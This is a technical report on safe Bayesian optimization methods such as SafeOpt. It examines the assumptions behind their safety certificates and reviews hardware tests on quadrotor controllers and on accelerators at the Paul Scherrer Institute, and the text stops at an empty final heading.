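# Hardware experiments with certified safe exploration on robots and physical systems

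## What does a safety certificate promise, and what must be supplied first?

Safe exploration means trying new settings or actions to learn from them without breaking a safety limit. It is a long-standing problem in AI safety, and researchers in control and in reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward) have worked on it since at least 2008. A learner improves by trying things whose outcome is unknown, and on a real machine one bad trial can end the experiment. A drone with badly chosen controller gains becomes unstable and crashes, and a chemical reactor that exceeds its critical temperature may be destroyed.

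Some learning methods come with a certificate, which is a proof that, under stated assumptions, all trials stay within the safety limits with at least a stated probability. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) presented the first of these methods to be widely used, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They tested it on film recommendations and on choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) soon used it to tune the controller of a small four-rotor drone, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, list rotary drives, a pendulum rig and legged robots among the later applications.

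SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimization, a family of search methods for functions that take a lot of time or resources to evaluate. These methods fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next trial. Many versions accept limits. Constrained Bayesian optimization may exceed them during the search, as long as the final answer respects them. Safe Bayesian optimization requires every trial to respect them, including the first.

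### The statistical model

Suppose each trial runs a machine with one setting, such as a pair of controller gains, and returns a safety value that must stay at or above a threshold h. An unknown function f maps each setting to its safety value. Without any assumption about f, a good result at one setting would provide no information about nearby settings, so no algorithm could guarantee safety at any setting beyond its starting point.

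The missing assumption comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a predicted value μ and an uncertainty σ (a standard deviation) at every setting, tried or untried. The uncertainty is small near measured settings. Far from all data, the model returns to its prior, the prediction and uncertainty the engineer chose before the first trial.

How fast the model moves from one to the other depends on the kernel, the part of the Gaussian process that says how similar the function's values are at two settings. A common choice in safe tuning is the Matérn-3/2 kernel. For a prior standard deviation of 1 it reads

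k(r) = (1 + √3·r) · exp(−√3·r),

where r is the distance between the two settings divided by the length scale. The length scale says how far a setting must move before the function's value may change a lot. At r = 0 the similarity is 1, at one length scale it is 0.48, and at two it is 0.14. A long length scale therefore amounts to a claim that the machine responds gently to changes in its settings.

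After one measurement y at one setting, with measurement noise of standard deviation s, the model's prediction at distance r is

μ(r) = k(r) · y / (1 + s²), with σ(r)² = 1 − k(r)² / (1 + s²).

With more measurements the formulas keep this shape, with a matrix of kernel values in place of the single one. To decide whether an untried setting is safe, the algorithm takes a pessimistic view of it: it lowers the prediction by β standard deviations and compares the result, μ − βσ, with the threshold. The number β is the confidence multiplier. (Sui and colleagues write it as the square root of β; the figures below are always the multiplier itself.)

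### One round of SafeOpt

The search begins from a safe seed, one or more settings that someone already knows to be safe. Each round then has four steps.

1. Build the safe set, the settings that the model currently certifies as safe. In the original algorithm a new setting enters if some certified setting has a lower bound high enough to survive the worst possible drop over the distance between them. That worst drop comes from the Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the function can change per unit of input. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped L, because in practice it was one more thing to tune, and admitted every setting whose own lower bound μ − βσ clears the threshold.

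2. Mark the possible best settings: members of the safe set whose upper bound, μ + βσ, is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set. Everything else has already lost.

3. Mark the possible expanders. A setting is an expander if a result as good as its upper bound would certify at least one setting that is still outside the safe set.

4. Among all marked settings, try the one with the widest gap between upper and lower bound. Measure, and update the model.

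Because of step 4, SafeOpt first spends its trials at the border of the safe set, where the gaps are usually widest, and pushes the border outwards. Once the border stops moving, it tries settings that could be the best. The search may stop when the widest remaining gap falls below a chosen accuracy, and SafeOpt then returns the setting with the highest lower bound. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) presents a later variant that works in two separate stages, first enlarging the safe set and then looking for the best setting inside it.

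These first versions used one number to measure both performance and safety. That suits a recommender system better than a robot, since a controller can track its target closely on average and still overshoot and exceed its input limits. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, gave each safety limit its own function and its own model, so a setting has to pass the test for every limit. They also let the models take context variables, which are measured conditions, such as battery level or flying speed, that affect the outcome but that the algorithm does not choose. Data gathered in one condition then inform predictions for neighbouring conditions, and a second kernel sets how strongly.

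### A worked example

Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior standard deviation is 1, the noise is 0.1, the multiplier is 2, the threshold is 0 and the kernel is Matérn-3/2. The engineer runs the seed setting once and measures a safety value of 1.5.

At the seed, the model now predicts 1.49 with an uncertainty of 0.10, so the lower bound is 1.29. The prediction falls and the uncertainty grows with distance r from the seed. The condition μ − 2σ ≥ 0 reduces to k(r) ≥ 0.805, which holds up to r = 0.47 length scales. At that distance the prediction is 1.20 and the uncertainty is 0.60, so the lower bound is zero. One good reading therefore certifies every point within 0.47 length scales of the seed.

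SafeOpt next tries the setting at the edge because it is the most uncertain of the certified settings. If that setting also returns 1.5, the border in that direction moves out to about 0.92 length scales. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer with the same model, following the usual rule of picking the highest upper bound, would instead try a setting 0.79 length scales from the seed, where the model gives about a 13% chance of a value below the threshold.

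Suppose the engineer has assumed a length scale twice as long as the true one. The certified radius is still 0.47 *assumed* length scales, but that is 0.93 true ones, so the step has doubled. At that point, the model with the correct length scale predicts a value of 0.77 with an uncertainty of 0.86. The lower bound is −0.94, so the point fails the test badly, and the chance that its true value lies below the threshold is about 18%, against 2.3% at the edge of the correctly computed set. A single measurement contains no information about the length scale, so the first evidence of the mistake may be the trial that goes wrong. Assuming a length scale half as long as the true one only halves the step and requires extra trials.

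The other inputs matter nearly as much. Each row of the table changes one of them and leaves the rest of the example alone.

| Change to the example | Certified radius, in true length scales |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Multiplier 3 instead of 2 | 0.31 |
| Prior standard deviation 2 instead of 1 | 0.23 |
| Assumed length scale twice the true one | 0.93 (unsafe) |
| Seed reading of 0.2 instead of 1.5 | None: the seed fails its own test |

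The last row shows why the threshold must be clearly below the seed's safety value. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that if the threshold equals the starting controller's performance, the algorithm cannot certify any neighbouring controller. They also explain that assuming large noise, a large prior variance and short length scales is more cautious but requires more trials.

### What the proof requires

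Sui and colleagues prove two guarantees that hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure probability the user picks. First, every setting the algorithm tries has a true value at or above the threshold. Second, after a finite number of rounds, given by a formula in the theorem, the algorithm recommends a setting within a chosen accuracy of the best one safely reachable from the seed.

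SafeOpt's guarantee covers only safely reachable settings. If a strip of unsafe settings separates the seed from a better region, SafeOpt never reaches that region, because no chain of certified steps crosses the strip. The gain from safe tuning therefore depends on where the seed lies, no matter how many trials follow.

Both halves rest on assumptions that someone has to supply before the first trial:

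- **A safe seed.** At least one setting must really meet every limit. The theorem takes this as given. In robotics the seed usually comes from a simulation or from an engineer's knowledge of the machine.

- **The right kernel.** The true function must belong to the family of functions that the kernel can build. Choosing the right type of kernel is not enough. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, note that a kernel of the correct type with the wrong length scale can still exclude the true function.

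- **A limit on complexity.** Proofs of this kind need a number B, an upper limit on the function's RKHS norm (the name comes from "reproducing kernel Hilbert space", the family of functions just mentioned). The norm measures how much kernel it takes to build the function. A single kernel-shaped bump of height 1.5 has a norm of 1.5, and with a prior standard deviation of 1 no function that reaches 1.5 anywhere can have a smaller one. Wigglier functions have larger norms.

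- **A Lipschitz constant**, in the original version of the algorithm.

- **A limit on the noise.** Sui and colleagues assume noise that never exceeds a known bound. Later proofs allow normally distributed noise of known strength.

- **An unchanging system.** The function must be the same at the last trial as at the first. Worn actuators or a new load can make old data misleading. If the changing condition is measurable it can enter the model as a context variable; otherwise the algorithm has to forget old data or model the drift, and the theorem above covers neither.

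The norm bound is the most troublesome item on the list. Engineers can argue about the others in physical terms, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a numerical norm bound from realistic prior knowledge except in trivial cases. In the sharpest formula they discuss, the multiplier β equals the norm bound B plus a term that grows with the amount of data and the confidence demanded. For the worked example, with δ at 1%, that term is 4.3 after the first measurement. Since the function seems to reach 1.5, B can hardly be below 1.5, so the smallest defensible multiplier is about 5.8 and the certified radius shrinks from 0.47 to 0.15 length scales. In a search over four tuned quantities, that would cut the certified volume to less than 1% of what a multiplier of 2 allows. The older formula in the 2015 theorem gives a multiplier of about 260 for the same case, and the measurement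 then certifies nothing beyond the seed.

A multiplier of 2 gives about 97.7% confidence at one setting, at one moment, if the model is right. The certificate needs bounds that hold at all settings and in all rounds at once. Thirty trials at the edge of the safe set, each with an independent 2.3% chance of failure, would have only an even chance of all being safe. Real runs do better because most trials lie inside the border and neighbouring results are related, but a multiplier of 2 is still far from a 99% guarantee over a whole experiment. Most practical applications nevertheless fix the multiplier at a value such as 2 or 3 as a rule of thumb, so the proof no longer applies.

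Fiedler and colleagues avoid the norm bound with LoSBO, an algorithm that computes its safe set from only two numbers, a Lipschitz constant L, which limits the slope, and a maximum noise E. A new setting is safe if the measured value at some tried setting, minus E, minus L times the distance between the two, is still above the threshold. If both numbers are right, the guarantee holds with no failure probability, and the Gaussian process only decides which settings to try. In the worked example, with E at 0.2, a slope limit of 2.8 per length scale would give the same radius of 0.47. An engineer can at least discuss a slope limit, but finding a trustworthy one still takes a sensitivity analysis or a simulation, as Stenger and colleagues observe, since measuring it on the machine would require trials that already have to be safe.

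### Whole trials, single actions and real damage

A SafeOpt certificate applies to one setting of the controller's parameters and covers a whole trial. During a five-second flight, a controller may issue hundreds of commands, but SafeOpt checks only the gains before take-off and the result after landing. The result includes a safety value that summarises the whole flight. For a robot near an obstacle, this value can be the smallest distance to the obstacle along the entire path. This works because the controller already handles the machine's motion from moment to moment, so SafeOpt only has to choose a few numbers that stay fixed during the trial.

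Other methods certify each action. In these settings, each action changes the machine's state and the next action starts from there, so a harmless action can still lead to a state from which there is no safe way to continue. Sui and colleagues describe an early approach by Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), which allows only behaviour that can, with high probability, recover from any state it visits. They call this the more general problem, but note that a feasible safe policy does not always exist, the algorithms are far more complex, and convergence is not guaranteed. SafeOpt can have a short loop and a strong theorem because it is restricted to settings without state changes. Certifying each action usually requires a model of how the machine moves, with valid error bounds, which SafeOpt does not need.

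In this report, a violation is a trial in which a measured safety quantity crosses its limit, whether or not damage follows. Stenger and colleagues use a similar definition, stating the limit for the noisy reading. The SafeOpt theorem instead concerns the true, noise-free value, so a violation can occur without contradicting it. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, a safe setting whose true value is 0.05 above the limit will read below it in about 31% of trials. A single small violation on a machine is therefore weak evidence against a certificate, while a large one is strong evidence.

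Crossing a limit does not necessarily break anything, because engineers often place the limit well short of harm. In their 2015 quadrotor work, Berkenkamp and colleagues set a minimum performance score, because an unstable controller scores far worse than a stable one over a long enough flight. A trial could therefore fall below the minimum with the drone still in the air. Many machines also have an interlock that stops operation when a signal crosses a hard limit, so a violation may do no more than lose an hour. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt is for cases where any violation is very serious, such as injury to a patient or a destroyed robot. If a crash merely wastes a run, an algorithm that tolerates a few crashes can explore more aggressively and may well find a better controller.

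## Can a quadrotor's controller be tuned in flight without a crash?

Five studies tuned quadrotor controllers with SafeOpt or a descendant of it, two to four gains at a time. None of them reports a crash during a search on a drone that stayed the same. When one group altered the drone partway through, standard SafeOpt crashed it, and another group ran its whole search in a simulator. (Other researchers protect flying quadrotors by checking every single command.)

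### The first flights

Berkenkamp and colleagues ran the first of these tests, which by their account was also the first use of safe Bayesian optimization on a real robot. They flew a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a consumer quadrotor with a proprietary on-board controller. That controller accepts a desired pitch angle and turns it into motor commands in a way they did not know. On top of it they put a simple control law for movement along one axis:

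u = k₁·(x − r) + k₂·v,

where u is the desired pitch, x the drone's position, r the position it should reach and v its velocity. The gain k₁ sets how strongly the drone reacts to a position error, and k₂ damps the motion. Overhead motion-capture cameras measured position, velocity and tilt, and separate controllers handled the other directions and the heading.

Each trial was a 5-second flight in which the target position jumped by 1 m. The score combined the squares of the position error, velocity, pitch, rotation rate and pitch command over 350 samples, with a minus sign so that higher is better.

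Before the first trial, Berkenkamp and colleagues supplied a grid of 10,000 gain pairs, with each gain between −0.6 and 0.1, and a seed of (−0.4, −0.4). The seed kept the drone stable but performed poorly, and lower gains made the drone unstable. They deliberately included positive gains, which are certain to crash it. They used a confidence multiplier of 2 and a Matérn-3/2 kernel with a length scale of 0.05 for both gains, so the grid was 14 length scales wide in each direction. At the certified radius from the worked example above, one reading would be enough to certify a change of about 0.024 in a gain, or three grid steps.

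The safety limit was a minimum score. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe the score as the improvement over 95% of the seed's cost, with the threshold at zero. Their printed formula puts the seed itself below the threshold, so it is almost certainly not the one they used. The surrounding text makes clear that they meant the threshold to lie a little below the seed's performance, so that a trial is unsafe if it does clearly worse than the seed. The printed noise level is also odd. It is 10% of the seed's performance, while the prior standard deviation is 5%, and with those values one flight would move the model's prediction only a fifth of the way to the measured score. Anyone repeating the test should check the settings against the group's released code.

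In 30 flights the algorithm never tried a gain pair that scored below the threshold, though that is too few to rule out an occasional failure. It used gains close to the seed for the first three flights, then took larger steps across the safe region, and finally tested gains near the best pair. With the best gains the drone completed the 1 m move quickly and smoothly. Berkenkamp and colleagues show the improvement as flight paths and give no percentage.

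They did not fly an ordinary Bayesian optimizer for comparison. They argue that it would have started at (0.1, 0.1), where the model is most uncertain, and that these gains make the drone unstable. That is true for their grid, but they chose to include gains that cause crashes, and they note that an engineer would leave these out in practice. Without positive gains, the optimizer would start at (0, 0), where the controller commands level pitch wherever the drone is. The drone would then drift, but it may well not crash within five seconds.

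### Separate limits and measured conditions

In the follow-up study, the group named the version with separate safety limits SafeOpt-MC (for "multiple constraints"). The study's first experiment is the same 30 flights just described, not a second clean run. In the next experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced the linear control law with a nonlinear one that computes the tilt needed for a desired acceleration. They tuned its time constant, which sets how fast the drone closes a position error, and its damping ratio. The seed was (0.9, 0.8), the task was again a 1 m step in 5 seconds, and the score was the average tracking error.

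The algorithm enlarged the safe region until it reached the safety limits, and it tried only safe settings. When the group removed the safety limit, the search covered a larger region and eventually tried an unsafe setting. This comparison is more informative than the argument about the first flights, because the unsafe setting came up during the search and did not depend on gains already known to crash the drone. The group had again assumed length scales of 0.05, which turned out to be more cautious than the real drone required.

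They also tuned a controller for several flying speeds, with speed as a context variable. The guarantee carries over to a new speed only if the model already certifies at least one setting as safe at that speed. Otherwise, the algorithm has to stop until an expert provides a safe starting point.

The changes that made SafeOpt practical also weakened its guarantees. Without the Lipschitz constant, Berkenkamp and colleagues can still prove in the follow-up that every trial is safe with high probability, but not that the algorithm explores everything it could safely reach. They also say that a constant multiplier, such as the 2 they used, roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial but no longer over the whole experiment.

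They chose all the kernel settings before the first flight and kept them fixed. The algorithm chooses its own data, and length scales re-estimated from such data are known to be poor, so the confidence bounds may miss the true function. The drawback of fixed settings is that a wrong length scale is never corrected.

### From two gains to four

SafeOpt in this form checks a fixed list of candidate settings. With a hundred values per gain, the list has 10,000 settings for two gains and 100 million for four. Duivenvoorden, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Particle Swarms for Safe Adaptive Controller Tuning*, report that with four gains, choosing the next trial could take several minutes. They replaced the list with particle swarms.

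A particle is a candidate setting that moves through the search range. At each step it is drawn towards the best setting it has found and the best the whole swarm has found. One swarm searches for expanders, favouring uncertain settings whose lower bound is close to the threshold. A second searches for possible best settings, and a third searches for the highest lower bound, which is the value those settings have to beat. The particles start from settings that the model has already certified, and a steep penalty keeps them inside the safe set. The swarms run entirely within the statistical model. The drone then flies once, with either the best expander or the best candidate optimum, whichever is more uncertain.

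The group again used an AR.Drone 2.0, this time with an L1 adaptive controller, a type that is notoriously hard to tune by hand. The controller continuously estimates the disturbance acting on the drone and cancels it, while a low-pass filter removes the part of the correction that changes too fast for the motors to follow. In the first experiment, the drone flew a circle 3 m in diameter, and the algorithm tuned the filter's cutoff frequency and the speed of the model that predicts the drone's response.

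The score was −500 times the mean squared radial error. The starting controller scored −16.97, a typical error of 18 cm. The safety limit was −25, or about 22 cm, which the group had found experimentally to be safe. The best setting scored −2.80, a typical error of 7.5 cm. Duivenvoorden and colleagues report this as an 83.5% reduction, which refers to the squared error; the typical error fell by 59%. The search found this setting at trial 43, and the remaining flights, until it converged after 187 trials, only confirmed that nothing better was within reach.

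Some of the 187 flights violated the limit. The group attributes the violations to its length scale of 0.6 for both quantities, which it calls relatively large and chose in order to explore faster. It reports no crashes but doesn't say how many flights violated the limit. This is a hardware case of the overlong length scale in the worked example. Violating the limit did not cause a crash because the limit marked a sloppily flown circle, well short of loss of control.

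The second experiment added the two corresponding settings for altitude and a climb of 0.5 m along the circle. The horizontal settings started from the optimum found in the first experiment. The group also assumed in the model that altitude and horizontal settings affect the cost independently, which reduces the number of trials needed. After 100 trials, the score had improved by 49.7%, from −14.60 to −7.34. Choosing each new trial took less than half a second of computing.

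The altitude error fell, but the horizontal error was higher than at the start, because the search had moved the horizontal settings away from their earlier optimum. Duivenvoorden and colleagues stopped the search before it converged, and they suggest that this or measurement noise could explain the increase.

Faster computing does not reduce the number of flights, which still grows exponentially with the number of tuned parameters. The paper lists three remedies: building more structure into the model, stopping earlier, or using longer length scales. Longer length scales led to the violations in the first experiment.

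### When the drone changes

All of these searches relied on the drone staying the same across trials. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, built a version of SafeOpt for drones that change and tested it by changing the drone or its task partway through an experiment. They assume that the change can't be measured, and so can't be used as a context variable, and that the algorithm receives only the score of each flight.

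Their algorithm runs ordinary SafeOpt and adds a check after every flight. It compares the measured score with the score that the model predicted and signals a change if

|measured − predicted| > a·σ + b,

where σ is the model's uncertainty at that setting, b is an allowance for noise, and both a and b grow slowly with the number of rounds since the last reset. The theoretical values of a and b make a false alarm unlikely on a drone that has not changed. Holzapfel and colleagues cut the first term to three quarters and the second to one quarter, because the full bound grows so wide in later rounds that it would miss some changes. Their trigger reacts sooner, but it no longer has the proven limit on false alarms.

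When the trigger fires, the algorithm goes through a fixed sequence.

1. It flies a backup controller and measures its score.
2. It discards all earlier data except the flight that set off the alarm.
3. It sets a new safety threshold relative to the backup's score.
4. It starts exploring again from the backup.

After a fixed number of learning rounds, the algorithm settles on the best controller it has found, and the trigger stays active. The trigger is more sensitive in this second phase than during exploration, when σ is large at the chosen settings and even a real change can stay below the threshold.

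A Crazyflie 2.1, a small research quadcopter, flew through waypoints under motion capture. The algorithm tuned four gains of the position controller, each between 0 and 10, a range that includes many unstable combinations. It started from the gains in the drone's firmware and also used them as its backup. The length scales came from simulation and the noise level from measurements on the real drone. The multiplier was set to 2 because the battery did not last long enough for a more cautious search. Most experiments had 20 flights, nine of them for learning. Holzapfel and colleagues concede that this is too few to find the best gains.

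The experiments tested three kinds of change. One switched the drone's path from a figure eight to an hourglass shape, which barely affected the scores, and the trigger correctly did not fire. Another added changes in altitude to the figure eight. The trigger fired, and after relearning, the new algorithm tracked the path better than SafeOpt did with its old controller. The harshest change kept the path the same but multiplied all gains of the inner attitude controller by a constant factor, 0.65 in simulation and 0.40 on the real drone. This has the same effect as giving the controller a wrong value for the drone's moment of inertia.

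| Method | Crashes in simulation (factor 0.65) | Crashes on the real drone (factor 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt that stops learning and keeps its best controller | None | 2 of 10 |
| SafeOpt that never stops exploring | 50 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| Event-triggered SafeOpt | None | None |

The 50 simulated crashes happened because the safe set still contained settings that the altered drone could not fly, and the algorithm, relying on its old data, kept trying them. SafeOpt with a fixed controller avoided this in simulation but still crashed the real drone twice. Holzapfel and colleagues add that consecutive flights were not fully independent, since one flight's gains had some influence on the next despite pauses between rounds.

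The hardware comparison is suggestive at best. A method that crashes in 20% of runs would still complete ten runs without a crash about 10% of the time. The simulation gives strong evidence against exploring endlessly after a change, but no evidence that the trigger prevents more crashes than keeping one controller. The performance plots for the real drone include only the runs without failures, which makes the two methods that crashed look better than they are.

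The safety proof for the new algorithm is short and rests on demanding assumptions. The drone must stay in one condition for some minimum time. The backup must be safe in every condition the drone might enter. The trigger must detect every change that matters, and the controller in use when a change happens must not lose control of the drone on that flight. The last assumption is needed because the trigger compares a finished flight with the prediction, so it cannot prevent a crash on the first flight after a change. It can only stop the algorithm from making more flights based on outdated data. Where the last assumption does not hold, Holzapfel and colleagues point to methods that interrupt a trial in progress.

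### Starting from a robust design

The seed in these experiments was either an existing weak controller or the manufacturer's default. Manzoni and Lovera (2025), in *Data-Driven Task-Specific Optimization of H∞ Controllers via Bayesian Optimization*, instead compute the seed with H∞ synthesis, a standard design method that takes a linear model of the machine and finds gains that keep the worst-case response to disturbances small. They identified a linear model of a quadrotor made by ANT-X and obtained four gains for its position and velocity control. This controller is cautious and works well near steady flight. When the real drone flew a circle of 1 m radius at 1 rad/s, its position error was 10 cm.

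At 2 rad/s the drone left the range where the linear model holds, and the error rose to 37.6 cm. Manzoni and Lovera used SafeOpt-MC to improve the gains for this faster circle. The safety limit on rotation rate was 10.5 rad/s, the drone's physical maximum. They allowed 25 values per gain, or 390,625 combinations, and at most 30 trials.

The paper describes the method as tuning on experimental data, but the 30 trials ran in a Simulink simulation, and the drone flew with only the final gains. In flight, these gains reduced the error from 37.6 to 14.8 cm (60.7%) at 2 rad/s. They also reduced it from 47.5 to 21.7 cm (54.3%) at 2.5 rad/s, a speed not used in the search, so they evidently carry over to a somewhat faster circle. The experiment provides no evidence about safe exploration in flight, because all the exploration took place in simulation.

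Two details suggest that moving the search onto the real drone would take more than replacing simulated data with flight data. Before the search, Manzoni and Lovera fitted the kernel settings to 35 samples spread over the entire search range. This is harmless in a simulator, but in flight it would mean trying 35 gain combinations without a certificate before starting a certified search of 30. The simulator also underestimated absolute errors. At 2 rad/s, it predicted 20.5 cm for the H∞ gains and 7.3 cm for the tuned ones, about half of what was measured on the drone. If it underestimated rotation rates by as much, settings that respected the limit in simulation could exceed it in the air.

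The controller lost some robustness in tuning. The gain margin, the factor by which the loop gain could grow before the linear model becomes unstable, fell from 22.5 to 16.2 dB, or from about 13 to about 6.5. The phase margin, which measures tolerance to delay, rose slightly, from 57.2 to 61.6 degrees. Manzoni and Lovera could calculate both margins because they had built a model for the first step. Without that model, the procedure would not have revealed the loss, because the search's safety limit covered only the rotation rate on one circle.

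## Can a particle accelerator be tuned without tripping its protection system?

The quadrotor searches tuned two to four gains, but an accelerator operator may have to adjust dozens of settings, and an interlock stops the beam if too much of it is lost. The fullest record of safe Bayesian optimization on such machines comes from the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland. At low beam current, the certified searches there ran without triggering an interlock. At full current, one certified version completed two runs and another triggered an interlock.

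A particle accelerator is a chain of magnets and electric fields that speeds up a beam of electrons, protons or other particles and keeps it narrow. The real machine always deviates from its idealized design, and the deviations drift. Simulations are usually too inaccurate to give the corrections in advance, so operators tune the machine by changing settings and watching the result. They repeat this tuning, which takes time away from experiments, whenever the machine drifts or a user asks for a different beam.

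A bad setting can send part of the beam into the surrounding equipment, which makes components radioactive and can damage them. In an X-ray laser, lost electrons slowly demagnetize the undulators, the rows of permanent magnets in which the beam gives off its X-rays. Detectors along the machine measure the losses, and on some machines a single detector above its limit triggers the interlock. The interlock usually prevents damage, so safe tuning mostly protects beam time. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* that restarting takes a long time and that operators often treat the trip level as off limits.

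### Searching one line at a time

With dozens of settings, SafeOpt's list of candidates is too large for any computer to store. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem with LineBO, which searches one-dimensional subspaces one at a time.

1. Start from the best setting so far and choose a direction. Moving in that direction usually changes many settings at once, in fixed proportions.
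2. Run Bayesian optimization along that line only. In the safe version, SafeLineBO, SafeOpt does this step. The safe set on a line is an interval, and only its two ends can enlarge it, so the computation is cheap.
3. Move to the best setting found on the line, choose a new direction and repeat. One Gaussian process covers all settings and keeps all measurements, so data from earlier lines help on later ones.

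The direction may be random, may change a single setting, or may follow an estimate of the steepest improvement.

SafeOpt's guarantee holds on every line, under the same assumptions as before. But because LineBO searches along lines, it can get from the seed to the best setting in one search only if the whole straight segment between them is safe. If the safe region is U-shaped, LineBO may get stuck, as Kirschner and colleagues concede, while SafeOpt can follow the bend.

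They also prove a convergence rate for LineBO with no safety limits and randomly chosen directions. After K lines, the remaining gap to the best value shrinks in proportion to K^(−2/(d−1)), where d is the number of independent directions in which the function varies. Halving the gap takes four times as many lines if d is 5, and about 740,000 times as many if d is 40. The theorem is therefore encouraging for a 40-setting machine only if most combinations of settings hardly matter. A second theorem gives a much faster rate once the search reaches a bowl-shaped region close to an optimum.

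### The first runs on an X-ray laser

SwissFEL, PSI's X-ray laser, accelerates short pulses of electrons to 6 GeV and sends them through undulators. Tuning aimed to increase the energy of the resulting X-ray pulses, measured by a gas detector. *Bayesian Optimisation for Fast and Safe Parameter Tuning of SwissFEL*, a conference paper on the same project by Kirschner, Nonnenmacher and colleagues, lists the 40 settings: 24 target values for the beam's position in the undulators, 5 quadrupoles (magnets that focus the beam) and 11 undulator gaps. Each position target could move by at most 80 micrometres in either direction. The software averaged ten measurements per trial, waited for the machine's feedback loops to settle and paused if the beam signal disappeared. It ran one to two trials per second.

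The safety limit was a minimum pulse energy, which is useful when operators tune the machine during a user's experiment but doesn't protect the equipment. The loss monitors were unavailable at the time for technical reasons. Violating the limit would have briefly produced weak X-rays.

For the comparisons, the group detuned the machine to a fixed poor starting point. Plain LineBO beat Nelder-Mead, a common search method that moves a small cluster of trial points towards better values, in two runs of each method. With 24 position targets and the pulse-energy floor, SafeLineBO stayed above the floor, while plain LineBO tried settings below it. SafeLineBO also improved faster, because it avoided settings that gave almost no light. After about 600 trials, or 15 minutes, the search had found a setting with higher pulse energy than the operators' previous one.

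The 2019 abstract reports tuning up to 40 parameters within safety constraints. However, the runs with the safety floor tuned only 24, and the caption for the single 40-parameter run lists the method as plain LineBO. The large-search and safe-search results therefore seem to come from different runs.

The safety certificate did not cover two parts of the procedure. SafeLineBO estimated its search direction from small moves around the current best setting, roughly one for each tuned quantity, and the outline by Kirschner and colleagues applies the safety test to the line search but not to these moves. The group also had to choose the kernel settings by hand. PSI's *News from SwissFEL* (2018) describes early shifts that scanned one setting at a time on the real machine, before any certificate existed, to find the kernel settings and the safe set.

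### Short steps and a margin

Tuning mistakes can do more damage at the second PSI machine, the High-Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA). It produces a 590 MeV proton beam with an average power of 1.3 MW, so losing a thousandth of the beam at full energy would deposit over a kilowatt in the equipment. Operators use the beam to make muons, pions and neutrons for experiments.

In 2022, Kirschner and colleagues added two precautions for HIPA. No trial may be further from the current best setting than 10% of the allowed range, because the feedback loops that keep HIPA's beam steady may not be able to follow a sudden large change. The pessimistic prediction for each protected signal must also stay at least 10% below its limit, to leave room for measurement noise. The small moves that determine the direction now have to pass the safety test too.

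The main version, A-LineBO-loc (A for ascent, "loc" for the limit on step size), makes two local trials per tuned quantity, draws a line from the old best setting towards the new one, and makes ten trials along it. C-LineBO-loc omits the local trials and changes one quantity at a time. A-LineBO and C-LineBO are the same methods without the step limit.

The model's parameters determined how cautious the certificate was. The group scaled each signal so that −1 means no loss and 0 means the limit. Before any data, the model predicted that every accelerator setting would be exactly at the limit, with a standard deviation of 1, so untried settings counted as unsafe. The model used a Matérn-5/2 kernel, a smoother relative of the one in the worked example, with a length scale of 20% of the range. The confidence multiplier was 1.

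If the worst signal at the starting point is halfway to its limit and there is no noise, these settings certify moves of up to 6% of the range. A multiplier of 2 would halve that distance. A multiplier of 1 gives only about 84% confidence at a single setting, so the formal guarantee does not apply, and the margin and short steps had to partly compensate.

### Two experiments on the proton accelerator

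The goal was to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 loss readings from around the machine by adjusting the strengths of quadrupoles in the low-energy beam line that leads to the first of HIPA's two cyclotrons. A well-shaped beam at this point causes fewer losses everywhere downstream. Any of 224 protected signals could stop the beam. Most were readings from beam loss monitors or measurements of current and temperature in collimators, which are blocks that trim the edge of the beam.

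In the first experiment, the team ran the beam at 100 microamperes, about a twentieth of the production current, and tuned five quadrupoles from a deliberately poor starting point. In the second, the team ran the beam at the full production current of about 1,930 microamperes and tuned all 16 quadrupoles in that beam line, starting from the operators' own settings. Both experiments included CMA-ES, a search method without safety limits that tries random settings around its current estimate and adapts how widely they vary.

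| Method | Low current, 5 quadrupoles | Full current, 16 quadrupoles |
|---|---|---|
| Nelder-Mead | Violations at steps 2–4, interlock at step 12 | Not reported |
| A-LineBO without safety limits | Interlock at step 19 | Not reported |
| CMA-ES | Violation at step 12, no interlock | Interlock, run ended after 50 steps |
| Safe search, one setting at a time (C-LineBO versions) | No interlock | Interlock, run ended after 110 steps |
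| Safe search with short steps (A-LineBO-loc) | No interlock | No interlock in two runs |

A signal could exceed its limit without triggering an interlock because the team used the signal's warning level as the limit where one existed, and the warning level is below the trip level. When an interlock triggers, it stops the beam before the software can record the value that caused it, so the size of the violation is unknown and the model can't be updated with the measurement that would correct it most.

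At low current, all the safe versions and CMA-ES reduced the loss score to about 0.1, and A-LineBO-loc did so fastest. The safety limits therefore did not worsen the final result here. They also appear to have prevented an interlock, since A-LineBO tripped the machine at step 19 without them but did not trip it with them. However, the comparison seems to rest on one run per method, and CMA-ES also avoided an interlock.

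The step limit in A-LineBO-loc saved time. C-LineBO, which could cross the whole safe region in one move, took about one and a half times as long because the feedback loops needed longer to settle after each large change. At full current the improvement was smaller, since the operators' settings were already close to the optimum. Kirschner and colleagues say that A-LineBO-loc matched or beat the loss level human operators reach.

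### Why a certified search tripped the machine

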